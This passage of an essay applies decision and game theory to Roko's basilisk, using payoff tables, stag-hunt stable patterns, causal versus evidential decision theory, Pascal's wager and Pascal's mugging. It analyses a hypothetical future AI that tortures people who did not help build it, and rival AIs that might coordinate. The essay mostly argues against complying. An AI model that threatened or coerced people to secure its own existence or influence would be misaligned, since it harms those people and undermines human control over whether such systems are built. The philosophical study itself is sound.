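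Let *n* = 10, *m* = 6, *c* = 1, *R* = 0, *P* = 100 and *L* = 20. These numbers are smaller than those in the running example, and there is no probability because the players' choices determine whether the AI exists. One player's payoffs depend on how many of the other nine contribute.

| Others who contribute | Her payoff if she contributes | Her payoff if she refuses | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
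| 0 to 4 | −1 | 0 | Refuse, by 1 |
| 5 | −21 | 0 | Refuse, by 21 |
| 6 to 9 | −21 | −120 | Contribute, by 99 |

In the middle row, her contribution would complete the AI. In the last row, the AI will exist whether or not she contributes, so she loses the 20 either way. Contributing only spares her the punishment.

If all ten refuse, each gets 0. Anyone who switched to contributing would lose 1, so this pattern is stable. If all ten contribute, each gets −21. Anyone who switched to refusing would get −120, so this pattern is stable too.

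If each person either definitely contributes or definitely refuses, no other pattern is stable. With one to five contributors, each loses 1 by contributing to an AI that is never built, and would rather stop. With exactly six, each contributor could prevent the AI by withdrawing, which would raise her payoff from −21 to 0. With seven to nine, the AI is built and anyone refusing would rather contribute.

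All ten people prefer the first stable pattern to the second, by 21 each. In the second pattern nobody is punished, but the threat of punishment keeps everyone contributing to an AI they would all prefer not to have.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a similar situation and compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that refusing while others comply is so terrible that even people who would normally cooperate with each other will comply. It suggests that refusing might be right, but that nobody has enough courage to do it.

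Comparing the game to a prisoner's dilemma makes refusing look harder than it is. A prisoner gains by defecting even if the other cooperates, but a player in this game gains nothing by contributing if the others refuse. This game is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each hunter wants to hunt the stag if the others will, but may settle for a hare because he doubts that they will.

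Timeless decision theory, which the defender uses to link a human to a future AI, also makes joint refusal easier. Ten exact copies of one person would all choose alike. They would refuse, because each would get 0 if they all refused and −21 if they all helped. Real people are not copies of each other, but two people who have worried about the basilisk are probably much more alike than either is like a superintelligence.

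The second pattern also requires enough people to know about the threat, since the AI spares anyone who has never heard of it. If only six of the ten have heard of it, each of them can prevent the AI by refusing to help, and will do so. If seven have heard of it, contributing out of fear becomes stable, because each expects the AI to be built even without her help. At least on his own assumptions, Roko therefore helped create the situation he wanted to prevent by publishing his argument. One LessWrong user found this hard to reconcile with his sincerity. Another replied that a frightened person has good reason to tell others, since a campaign against the AI needs allies.

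### What could move people from one pattern to the other

Each player's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose she thinks each of the other nine will contribute with the same probability, independently of one another and of her own choice. Weighting the three rows of her table by their probabilities gives these results.

| Chance that each other person contributes | Chance that at least six of them do | Better act |
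|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | Refuse, by 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.3% | Refuse, by 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.5% | Contribute, by 0.1 |
| 40% | 9.9% | Contribute, by 5.6 |
| 50% | 25.4% | Contribute, by 19.5 |

Contributing becomes her better choice once she puts the chance that each of the others will contribute at just under 30 per cent. At that point she still expects most people to refuse, and the chance that the AI will exist without her help is only about one in forty. If everyone reasons this way, a rumour that raises each person's estimate from 20 to 40 per cent could make all ten contribute.

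Believing that the AI is inevitable removes the first two rows of her table and leaves a choice between −21 and −120. If all ten believe this, all ten contribute, and the AI comes to exist. They will think the outcome proved them right, although each would have had 0 if they had all refused.

Albert Burneko's essay *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026) accuses the AI industry of encouraging the belief that AI is inevitable. Burneko was responding to two Anthropic engineers who had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, one of whom put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He objects that most people who make such predictions go on building AI. He thinks they want AI "accepted as inevitable" so that the debate moves from whether to build it to how, and that they don't believe humans could decide together to forbid a technology that might kill them. He calls this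 the basic trick of Roko's basilisk, because it presents an imagined future as fixed and as something people should react to.

The charge fits the versions in *Silicon Valley* and The Conversation better than it fits Roko, who wanted people to reject the design. Defector itself retells the basilisk as advice to work towards the AI's creation. The essay also ridicules the idea that current AI could be dangerous, but its point about inevitability doesn't depend on that, because people can talk themselves out of making a collective choice about a technology whether it is dangerous or harmless.

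Burneko's evidence about the engineers' motives is weaker. In the game, someone who expects at least six others to build the AI may join them to avoid punishment while sincerely wishing that nobody would build it. A real engineer might keep working because she thinks the technology will be less dangerous if careful people work on it. Her continued work shows that she doubts the others will stop, but she may still think they should. One of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned.

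The basilisk's threat can also work on someone who is unsure whether the AI will exist. Suppose a player thinks that the AI will either exist whatever she does or fail by too wide a margin for her help to matter. Contributing saves her 99 in the first case and loses her 1 in the second, so it is better whenever she gives the first case a probability above 1 per cent. Being told that the AI is inevitable would therefore affect her choice even if she were only slightly persuaded.

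Assurance that others will refuse has the opposite effect. A dependable group of five refusers is enough to protect everyone, because the other five people can't reach the threshold of six, so she doesn't need to trust all nine of the others. Once the people outside the group know about it, they will want to refuse too, because contributing would lower their payoff by 1 and achieve nothing. Nobody in the group has a reason to leave it. Even if all five outsiders contributed, a member who joined them would complete the AI and get −21 instead of 0.

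If building the AI takes *m* of *n* people, a blocking group needs *n* − *m* + 1 members. If any two of the ten could build it, nine would have to refuse, and if it took all ten, one refusal would be enough. How practical Roko's conclusion is therefore depends heavily on how many people such a project needs, which nobody knows for a superintelligence.

Promises alone may not assure players that the others will refuse. Even a player who plans to contribute would promise to refuse, because she wants the others to refuse. If they do, she loses 1 instead of 21. Inspections would be more convincing, since building an AI leaves more traces than a small donation does.

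An enforceable agreement could change the payoffs, for example by fining anyone who contributes. A fine above 99 would make refusing better whatever the others did, so the second pattern would no longer be stable. A fine of 50 would leave it stable, because −71 is still better than −120. But it would raise the tipping point from about 30 per cent to about 63 per cent, so players could doubt each other much more and still refuse. They would have to collect the fine before the AI existed, since afterwards it could protect the people who had helped it.

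### Whether one person can choose for the group

A person who accepts all of this may still feel that it doesn't answer her own question. She can agree that everyone should refuse, but she controls only one of the ten choices. If six others are going to contribute, she can't get the payoff of 0, and the fact that the group could have had it doesn't reduce her punishment. Roko's argument is meant for the people who choose what to build, and the person deciding from the payoff table may not be one of them.

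This reply is correct about the two rows, but she has other options. She can argue against the design in public, join a blocking group or support an agreement with inspections. These take effort, and one person may change little. But success would benefit all ten people, so someone who cares about the others has more reason to try than her own payoff of 21 gives her.

The reply also needs evidence that enough other people will contribute. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users. Of 1,606 respondents, 142 had felt anxious about the basilisk and another 189 had felt anxious but said that they worried about everything, which together make up 21 per cent. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent readers in general. Feeling anxious is also very different from helping to build an AI, but even if each of the other nine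 players had a 21 per cent chance of contributing, refusing would still be better by about 1.

Contributors are more likely to be people who build AI for ordinary reasons, such as a salary or the hope of curing diseases. They would lose nothing by leaving the punishment out of their design, so following Roko's proposal would be much easier for them than giving up their work. The proposal fails if an AI could adopt the punishment later. To be safe from the basilisk, people would then have to reject every design that might develop into one. Their position would be closer to what Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* calls "Anti-Natalism about AI", the view that artificial intelligence is too dangerous to create.

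## Whether one person's choice changes which column comes true

In the game among ten people, the players' choices determine whether the AI exists. The original payoff table leaves this out by giving the AI the same probability *p* in both rows, which assumes that one person's help doesn't affect whether anyone builds it. The danger of this assumption is easiest to see in a table where the choice much more obviously affects which column comes true.

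### Columns that make refusing dominant

Suppose the person choosing divides the possibilities into "I am punished" and "I am not punished". With the numbers from the running example, her table looks like this:

| | I am punished | I am not punished |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −1,000,150 | −150 |
| Refuse | −1,000,000 | 0 |

Refusing saves her 150 in both columns, whether or not she is punished, so it strictly dominates. But the same argument would show that nobody should ever give in to a threat, even when the threatener is certain to carry it out.

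The philosopher James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), illustrates the mistake with a protection racket. A man offers to protect a driver's parked car for $10. Drivers who refuse come back to a smashed windscreen, and drivers who pay find the windscreen intact. If a new windscreen costs $400, the driver's table is:

| | Windscreen smashed | Windscreen intact |
|---|---|---|
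| Pay | −$410 | −$10 |
| Refuse | −$400 | $0 |

Refusing is better by $10 in both columns, but the driver should obviously pay. Paying moves her from the first column to the second, so she is choosing between losing $10 and losing $400. Ignoring the effect of a choice on which column comes true could also make theft look sensible. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author called crazy88, gives an example in which the columns are "charged with theft" and "not charged". Stealing a coat then dominates leaving it, because a person is better off with the coat whether or not she goes to jail.

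The table for being punished has the same flaw, because the AI punishes people for refusing. One remedy is to give each row its own probabilities. If she contributes, her probability of punishment is 0, so her expected utility is −150. If she refuses, the probability is 0.001, so her expected utility is −1,000. These figures match the original table, so contributing is still better by 850.

This remedy comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. According to Titelbaum's *Decision Theory*, the statistician Leonard Savage had given each column a single probability and required the acts and states to be independent. In 1965 Jeffrey replaced that single probability with the probability of the state given the act. One of his examples is a country deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will make the same choice.

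| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. But someone who believes in deterrence might put the probability of war at 0.1 if both countries arm and 0.8 if both disarm. Arming then has an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30, so arming is better.

The link between act and state has to be strong enough to outweigh the advantage of the dominant act. If the probability of war after disarming were 0.5 instead of 0.8, disarming would have an expected utility of 0 and would still be better. The two acts tie at 0.6. In the protection racket, paying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a smashed windscreen by more than 2.5 percentage points, because 2.5 per cent of $400 is $10. So we need to know how much a person's choice affects which column comes true, and what she stands to gain or lose from that effect.

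### Causal and evidential independence

"The AI is built" is a better column than "I am punished", because refusing to help does nothing to bring the AI about. But contributing is supposed to help bring it about. If help had no effect, the AI would have no reason to want any. The columns of the original table are therefore not perfectly independent of the rows, and the degree of dependence varies with whether we mean causal or evidential independence.

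One person's help probably has very little causal effect. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a similar problem with voting. If one candidate has 50,220 votes and the other has 50,833, an extra vote for the loser doesn't change who wins. One more donation to a large AI project would usually make just as little difference. But a small chance of making the difference still counts. If there is one chance in ten million that the AI will exist only because of one person's help, that help raises the AI's probability of existing by 0.0000001.

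Her choice might be much stronger evidence about the AI than its causal effect suggests. If she gives in to the argument, she learns that it can persuade someone with her beliefs and fears, and people with similar ones may be giving in too. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each would raise the AI's probability by 0.0000001 by contributing. If she were sure that they would all choose as she does, the AI would be 0.001 more probable given that she contributes than given that she refuses, which is 10,000 times the effect of her own help.

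Evidential decision theorists maximise what Joyce calls an act's news value, and causal decision theorists maximise what he calls its efficacy value. The two usually agree, because most acts that are signs of a good result are signs because they cause it. They could differ greatly for a person deciding whether to help build the AI.

The other people don't have to be exact copies of her. Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent who will make the same move 90 per cent of the time, though a causal decision theorist would still defect. In their example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who cooperates can therefore expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and one who defects can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

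A weaker link would still matter to an evidential decision theorist considering the basilisk. If she took her own contribution as evidence that each of the 10,000 others was 10 percentage points more likely to contribute, she would expect about 1,000 more contributors and put the AI's probability about 0.0001 higher.

But her choice may tell her less than this, because she already knows a lot about herself. If fear connects her choice with other people's, she can notice her fear before she decides, and her choice may then add little evidence. The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in this way, arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge will usually not choose an act merely because it would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein reply that the defence fails in their example of the request linked to a scandal. Whether it works for the basilisk depends on how well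 people understand why they find the argument persuasive, and many probably don't understand this well.

### Nozick's two principles

Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem is about which kind of independence should matter. He called it *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, and the two principles are dominance and maximising expected utility. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, show how the conflict between them depends on the columns. If the columns are the two possible predictions, taking both boxes dominates. But the columns could instead be whether the predictor is right:

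| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, even though the boxes and payoffs are the same as before.

Nozick used another case to show that expected utility can also mislead. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inherited disease genetically linked to a liking for academic work, and Tom did not have it. Joe would prefer to be an academic, but he notices that choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild for Joe to choose athletics for that reason, because his choice of career cannot change who his father is. He concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state.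 Thirty years later, Joyce reported a broad but not universal consensus that causal decision theory is right where the two theories disagree.

The person choosing might not know whether her act has any influence. Schmidtz and Wright illustrate this with a hypothesis associated with the statistician Ronald Fisher, that a single gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. If the columns are "I get cancer" and "I don't", smoking dominates for anyone who enjoys it, but choosing to smoke on that basis is only good advice if the hypothesis is true. They suggest using "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer" as the columns instead. A smoker can't change which of these is true, and smoking no longer dominates.

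### A condition that includes her influence

The same method works for the basilisk if the columns describe how the AI's existence depends on her choice, rather than only whether it will exist. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the AI comes to exist if she refuses, and *p*₁ the probability that it does if she contributes. Suppose her help never prevents the AI from existing. Then the probability that it exists whatever she does is *p*₀, and the probability that it exists only if she helps is *p*₁ − *p*₀. As in the game among ten people, *L* is the loss from living in a world with the AI.

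| | Exists whatever she does (*p*₀) | Exists only if she helps (*p*₁ − *p*₀) | Never exists (1 − *p*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | *R* − *c* − *L* | *R* − *c* − *L* | −*c* |
| Refuse | −*P* − *L* | 0 | 0 |

A person's choice can't affect which column is true, because each column already specifies what would happen whichever option she chose. Columns like these matter especially to causal decision theorists. Joyce points out that the standard versions of their theory apply only when the problem is described in a very specific and detailed way, whereas Jeffrey's formula gave the right answer even with columns for being punished.

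In the first column, *L* appears in both rows, so it gives her no reason to choose either act. In the middle column, she suffers *L* only if she contributes. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives:

Contribute: *p*₁(*R* − *L*) − *c*

Refuse: −*p*₀(*P* + *L*)

Contributing has the higher expected utility when *p*₁*R* − *p*₁*L* − *c* is greater than −*p*₀*P* − *p*₀*L*. Moving the punishment to the left side and the cost and the losses to the right side gives the condition:

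*p*₁*R* + *p*₀*P* > *c* + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*L*

The reward is multiplied by *p*₁ because she gets it only if she contributes, and the punishment is multiplied by *p*₀ because she suffers it only if she refuses. The last term is the harm she should expect to cause by helping. If her help makes no difference, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal, the last term is zero, and the condition reduces to the original *p*(*R* + *P*) > *c*.

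*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* uses the same probability *p* for the AI whether or not a person helps, but it also warns that the more people believe the AI is inevitable, the more they will cooperate and the more likely it will become. Unlike the paper's inequality, the new condition can represent this effect because it uses separate probabilities for the AI with and without a person's help.

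### The selfish and the impartial chooser

In the running example, suppose *p*₀ is 0.001 and her help raises the probability by 0.0000001, so *p*₁ is 0.0010001. The expected punishment for refusing is still 1,000 and the cost of contributing is still 150, so contributing is better by 850 before she counts *L*. How much *L* reduces that advantage depends on whose losses she includes.

| Losses she counts | *L* | Amount subtracted | Remaining surplus |
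|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Her own loss of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 849.9 |
| A loss of 2 for each of 8 billion people | 16,000,000,000 | 1,600 | −750 |

Someone who cares only about herself can practically ignore *L*. Even if living under the AI would be as bad for her as the punishment, her help adds only 0.1 to her expected loss. The impartial chooser, who gives everyone's losses the same weight as her own, should refuse, even though the loss for each person is 2, a tiny fraction of the punishment she risks.

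Refusing can be better even if she isn't completely impartial. At a loss of 2 per person, it is better if she gives a stranger's losses more than about 53 per cent of the weight she gives her own. If the AI would do more harm, she should refuse even if she cares much less about strangers. Suppose it would punish one person in 10,000, and each of them would lose 1,000,000. The average loss would be 100 per person and her help would cause an expected loss of 80,000, so she should refuse if she gave strangers' losses just over 1 per cent of the weight she gives her own.

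People end up worse off if many of them follow the selfish calculation. Suppose a million people face the same choice, and each contribution adds 0.0000001 to the AI's probability. If they all refuse, the probability stays at 0.001, and each person has an expected utility of −0.001 × 2,000,000 = −2,000, because a refuser who lives to see the AI suffers both *P* and *L*. If they all contribute, the probability rises to 0.101, and each has an expected utility of −150 − 0.101 × 1,000,000 = −101,150. By raising the probability, each contribution lowers each contributor's expected utility by only 0.1, but a million contributions lower it by 100,000.

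An evidential decision theorist can therefore reach a different answer even if she is selfish. She uses the same condition but treats *p*₁ and *p*₀ as the probabilities of the AI given that she contributes and given that she refuses. If she is sure that 10,000 like-minded people will choose as she does, *p*₁ and *p*₀ differ by about 0.001. Her own *L* of 1,000,000 then subtracts about 1,000 instead of 0.1, and refusing is better by about 150. With the weaker link, where the difference was about 0.0001, *L* subtracts about 100 and she should still contribute.

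Under functional decision theory, she would also take some of these people into account, but only those whose choices come from the same reasoning as hers. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theorists can form successful voting coalitions for this reason, even though no single vote is likely to decide an election. Functional decision theorists could refuse to contribute together in the same way. She would not take into account people who contribute for the salary, even if their choices matched hers.

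One could object that the impartial calculation relies on a probability too small to take seriously. The basilisk also relies on small probabilities, but the objection applies less strongly to it. A person who ignored everything less likely than one in a million would ignore her chance of bringing the AI about but still count her one-in-a-thousand risk of punishment. She would then contribute, even if she cared about everyone equally.

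### Evidence about *p*₁ − *p*₀

Nobody can observe *p*₁ − *p*₀ directly, because only one of her two acts happens. She can't avoid this problem by treating the columns as equally likely. According to Muehlhauser and crazy88, a standard objection to that method is that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather would give rain a probability of a half if the states were rain and no rain, but two-thirds if they were heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain. In the three-column table, equal probabilities would imply a one-in-three chance that her help would determine whether the AI exists.

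The number of people already working on the AI is a better guide, but the average effect of their work can differ greatly from the effect of adding one more person. If 10,000 contributors together raised the AI's probability by 0.001, the average contribution would be 0.0000001. An additional engineer might add much less if the project already had more applicants than jobs. If the next candidate would have done the work 99 per cent as well, her taking the job would add only 1 per cent of the work's contribution. A donor's effect similarly depends on whether somebody else would have given the money. Studying comparable projects that lost staff or funding would provide some evidence about both effects.

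The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ also depends on what she helps with. Work that brings superintelligence closer in general may do very little to make an AI with this particular rule more likely. Her help could even make that AI less likely, for example if news of her contribution alarmed people who could stop the project. In that case, *p*₁ would be lower than *p*₀, and the harm the AI would do to others would become a reason to contribute.

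How precise the evidence has to be depends on *L*. At a loss of 2 per person, the impartial chooser should refuse if her help raises the AI's probability by more than about 0.00000005, which is half the figure in the example. No study of past projects could reliably tell those two numbers apart. At a loss of 100 per person, the break-even point is about one in 940 million, so she should refuse even if her estimate is 90 times too high.

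For the selfish chooser with an *L* of 1,000,000, the break-even rise in probability is 0.00085, or 8,500 times the rise in the example. An ordinary donor can be confident that her influence is much smaller. The head of a leading AI project might not have that confidence. If her help would raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, she should refuse for purely selfish reasons.

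## Rival AIs and very small probabilities

Every table so far has included only one AI that cares whether people helped it. A person deciding whether to contribute might also have to fear an AI that punishes people for helping. The basilisk closely resembles Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God, and the best-known objection to the wager is that it makes a similar omission. Philosophers have argued over that objection for nearly three centuries.

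### Pascal's three arguments

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) set out the wager in unfinished notes, the *Pensées*. He argued that someone who doesn't know whether God exists should bet on God, by believing or at least by taking steps towards belief, such as having masses said. In *The Logic of Pascal's Wager* (1972), the philosopher Ian Hacking found three separate arguments in the notes. "Each is valid", he wrote in a passage that Archie (2006) reproduces in *Blaise Pascal, 'Pascal's Wager'*. He meant that the conclusions follow from the premises; the premises themselves are much harder to defend.

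Hacking's first argument is from dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets it out like this:

| | There is a God | There is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on God | everything is won | life goes on as before |
| Bet against God | misery | life goes on as before |

Here, even the worst outcome of betting on God is no worse than the best outcome of betting against. The encyclopedia calls this superdominance, and it is a stronger condition than dominance. A superdominant act is a safe choice even if it influences which column comes true, so this argument avoids the mistake of refusing to pay the protection racket because refusing dominates.

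Two versions of the basilisk have this form. In one, contributing requires no sacrifice, so it yields 0 at worst, which is also the best a refuser can get. In the other, an engineer enjoys her work and gets 50 in both columns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes a similar case, in which the believer is happier than the atheist even in a world without God, with 250 units to the atheist's 200. Both versions of the basilisk leave out *L*, the loss from living in a world with the punishing AI. If contributing could bring about that loss, the worst outcome of contributing might be worse than anything a refuser faces.

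Pascal imagined an opponent who objects that he may be wagering too much. This stake corresponds to *c* in the basilisk's table. Pascal's second argument, from expectation, allows for it. He supposes that God is as likely to exist as not. Staking one life on an even chance of winning two is then a fair bet, since 0.5 × 2 = 1, and staking it to win three is a good one. Eternal happiness is worth far more than three lives. Hacking called the probability of one half "a monstrous premiss". Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely, as with a lottery ticket that will either win or lose.

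The third argument, from dominating expectation, doesn't require a probability of one half. If the reward is infinite, wagering for God has the higher expected utility at any probability above zero.

| Hacking's argument | What it requires | Version of the basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Wagering costs nothing if God does not exist | Contributing is free, or pleasant enough to repay its cost |
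| Expectation | A particular probability | The running example, with *p* = 0.001 and a finite punishment |
| Dominating expectation | An infinite payoff | Endless torture, at any probability above zero |

People who say the punishment is so terrible that its probability hardly matters are relying on the third argument, usually without the infinite payoff it requires. An AI with limited resources can't inflict infinite suffering. For any finite *P*, refusing is better when the probability of punishment is below *c* divided by *P*.

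An infinite punishment would cause a different problem, because expected utility would no longer favour either contributing or refusing. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has half of an infinite expectation, which is still infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same is true of someone who ignores the wager and goes for a hamburger, because he might end up believing anyway. Similarly, a contributor runs some risk that the AI will misread its records and punish her, so her expected loss would be infinite, as the refuser's would be.

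In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler examines how the basilisk draws on older religious arguments. She treats expectations about a superintelligence with aims of its own as implicit religion, in which secular beliefs and practices play a religious role. This interests her because LessWrong's users openly reject religion and hope to perfect human rationality. Critics have had a long time to look for weak points in an argument with religious roots, though those roots don't make it wrong.

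### An AI that punishes contributors

In 1746 Denis Diderot objected that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. Pascal's column for "God does not exist" covers only the non-existence of his Catholic God, so it includes cases where other gods exist, some of whom might punish Catholics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an invented example, the Professor's God, who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who adopt belief out of self-interest.

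The basilisk's never-built column includes the cases in which people build some other AI. Suppose one such AI would impose a punishment *P*′ on contributors and leave refusers alone, and let *q* be the probability that it is built. To keep the table simple, assume that at most one of the two AIs will exist.

| | Punishes refusers (*p*) | Punishes contributors (*q*) | Neither exists (1 − *p* − *q*) |
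|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | *R* − *c* | −*P*′ − *c* | −*c* |
| Refuse | −*P* | 0 | 0 |

Contributing now has an expected utility of *pR* − *qP*′ − *c*, and refusing still has one of −*pP*. Contributing is better when

*p*(*R* + *P*) − *qP*′ > *c*

If the second AI also rewards refusers, that reward adds to *P*′. With the new column, contributing also no longer dominates refusing in the free version of the basilisk, because a contributor who gives up nothing can still lose *P*′.

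Suppose both punishments in the running example are 1,000,000. The expected gain from contributing, before subtracting the cost of 150, depends on *q*.

| Probability of the second AI, *q* | Expected gain from contributing | Better act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Contribute, by 850 |
| 0.0005 | 500 | Contribute, by 350 |
| 0.00085 | 150 | Tie |
| 0.0009 | 100 | Refuse, by 50 |
| 0.0015 | −500 | Refuse, by 650 |

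With equal punishments and no reward, the condition simplifies to (*p* − *q*)*P* > *c*. The advice depends on the difference between two small probabilities, and nobody can estimate either of them well. Someone who thinks each lies somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.002 should put the expected gain anywhere between −1,500 and 1,500. Making the punishments worse doesn't help her decide. If both were a trillion, she should contribute whenever *p* exceeded *q* by more than 0.00000000015, but she would still have to find out which probability was larger.

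She might decide not to assign probabilities to such things, as some critics of Pascal recommend in the case of God. She then can't use expected utility to choose, and neither row of the table dominates the other.

This objection doesn't comfort some people who worry about the basilisk, because it seems to mean that an AI might torture them whatever they do. They have a point, since with *q* at 0.0009 both choices are bad, with an expected utility of −1,050 for contributing and −1,000 for refusing. The objection applies only to the claim that contributing is the way to escape torture.

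### Whether the two AIs are equally likely

Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others. George Schlesinger proposed that when several gods offer infinite rewards, we should bet on the most probable one. Jeff Jordan would dismiss gods that have no living tradition behind them. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Pasternack (2012) answers that people also traditionally believed that demons spread disease, and that an atheist has no reason to trust tradition.

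Pasternack prefers to exclude rivals by rules that any decision table must satisfy. He leaves out a trickster god who treats identical worshippers differently on a whim, because there is no stable outcome to write in the cells. Excluding a similarly capricious AI makes little difference to the comparison between contributing and refusing. If it would torture contributors and refusers with the same probability, it adds the same expected loss to both rows.

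Tradition is no guide to AIs that don't exist yet. Other defenders of Pascal rely on a preference for simple hypotheses, but that doesn't help either, because an AI that punishes people who refused to help build it is no simpler a hypothesis than one that punishes people who helped.

A better reason to expect a difference is that people build AIs for a purpose. In a LessWrong discussion, *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, one user argued that there are too many possible AIs to obey any particular one, since another might punish you for it. A second user replied that future AIs won't be a random sample of possible minds, because people will build systems they expect to be useful and almost all possible minds could do nothing useful. Nearly all the probability, on this view, belongs to a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The second user allowed that the objection might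 still succeed, but said it needed an argument about which AIs are likely.

Defenders of the basilisk can supply part of a reason to think *p* is larger than *q*. An AI with goals can pursue them only if it exists, so almost any AI has benefited from its builders' work. Far fewer would have a reason to regret that work, so *p* should be larger. In the running example, however, contributing is better only if the second AI is less than 85 per cent as likely as the first.

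This reply is a stronger argument for rewards than for torture. An AI might favour its builders without wanting to harm everyone else, just as a company can favour its founders without harming people who invested elsewhere. If the AI gave contributors 10,000 and did nothing to refusers, the expected gain at *p* = 0.001 would be 10, far less than the cost of contributing.

The reply must also account for AIs that value restraint. Developers who fear a reckless race might train a system to value caution, and it could disapprove of people who had helped an extortionate AI out of fear. William James suspected that God would take particular pleasure in denying the reward to people who believed for Pascal's reasons. A cautious AI probably wouldn't torture anybody, but it could still reduce the expected gain from helping by withholding benefits from contributors. If it had a 10 per cent chance of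 existing and withheld benefits worth 9,000, it would reduce the expected gain by 900, as much as the torturer with *q* = 0.0009 does. Like the basilisk, it would need some reason to follow through after people had already helped.

Suppose *n* competing projects are equally likely to produce the punishing AI, the total probability is still 0.001, and each AI would punish everyone who hadn't helped its own project. Helping one project protects a person from only one of the possible AIs, so the expected gain is 1,000/*n*. With two projects it is 500, and contributing is still better. With six it is about 167, and with seven it is about 143, so she should refuse.

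Pascal's defenders similarly argue that the wager at least supports believing in some god, because every jealous god punishes unbelievers. But a jealous god may hate a rival's worshippers more than unbelievers. If each of two AIs punished a competitor's helper twice as severely as someone who had stayed out, helping one project would reduce a person's expected punishment from that AI by 500 and increase her expected punishment from the other by 500. She would be worse off by the 150 she gave up to help.

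One reply is that AIs capable of competing for influence over the past could also agree, without communicating, to accept help given to any of them. A donation to AI research in general might then satisfy them all. But a donor who relied on this would have to predict the terms of an agreement among AIs that nobody has designed yet. Each AI would also still prefer the research that made its own existence more likely.

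AIs that ignore the past do the least to cancel the threat. *Pascal's Wager*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a competition between a god who rewards everyone and a jealous god who rewards only his followers. Wagering for the jealous god dominates, because the generous one rewards people either way. Similarly, an AI that treats contributors and refusers alike adds a column to the payoff table in which their payoffs differ only by *c*.

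But such AIs make the basilisk less probable. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving and expects one in 500 of the possible systems to punish refusers. Then *p* is 0.001. If she expects one in 5,000, *p* is 0.0001 and refusing is better, even if no AI would punish a contributor.

### Pascal's mugging

If a person concludes that *p* is tiny, a defender of the basilisk can always imagine a worse punishment to offset it. Yudkowsky described this general problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back double the money tomorrow. Pascal declines and puts the chance of repayment at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Eventually the mugger claims magical powers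 and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happiness. If Pascal gives him one chance in 10 quadrillion of delivering, the expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet even though the promised reward is finite.

Pascal might reply that larger promises are less believable. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who thinks the chance of receiving *x* days is 1 in 1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000). His expected gain is then less than a millionth of a day, however large *x* is. The mugger responds by adding colleagues who silently make him the same promise. Their number doubles with each extra day on offer, so the expected gain again grows without limit. Pascal can choose a probability that falls even faster, but he would be choosing it to avoid handing over his wallet.

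Hiller and Hasan's own solution is a version of the many-gods objection. The mugger points to one remote possibility, that handing over the wallet will bring Pascal enormous happiness. But some other stranger might give him the same happiness for keeping it. As far as Pascal can tell, the remote possibilities on each side are equally good and equally likely, so they cancel. Hiller and Hasan don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. Driving a car, for example, very slightly raises the risk of climate harm and is less likely to lower it, so that small risk doesn't cancel and still counts.

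They also argue that the mugger's request is evidence against him, because a being with such powers would hardly need someone's money. This second argument doesn't apply well to the basilisk, because even the most powerful AI depends on people to build it.

Whether the first argument applies here depends on where a person's probability comes from. If she gives the basilisk one chance in a trillion because she can't rule it out, she can't rule out its opposite either, and the two may well cancel. A probability of 0.001 should have some evidence behind it, such as what developers intend and how their systems behave. The basilisk would be built on this planet, perhaps within decades, so people can study its likely causes, as they can't with a visitor from another dimension. But the evidence might favour either AI, and she would have to look at it to find out which.

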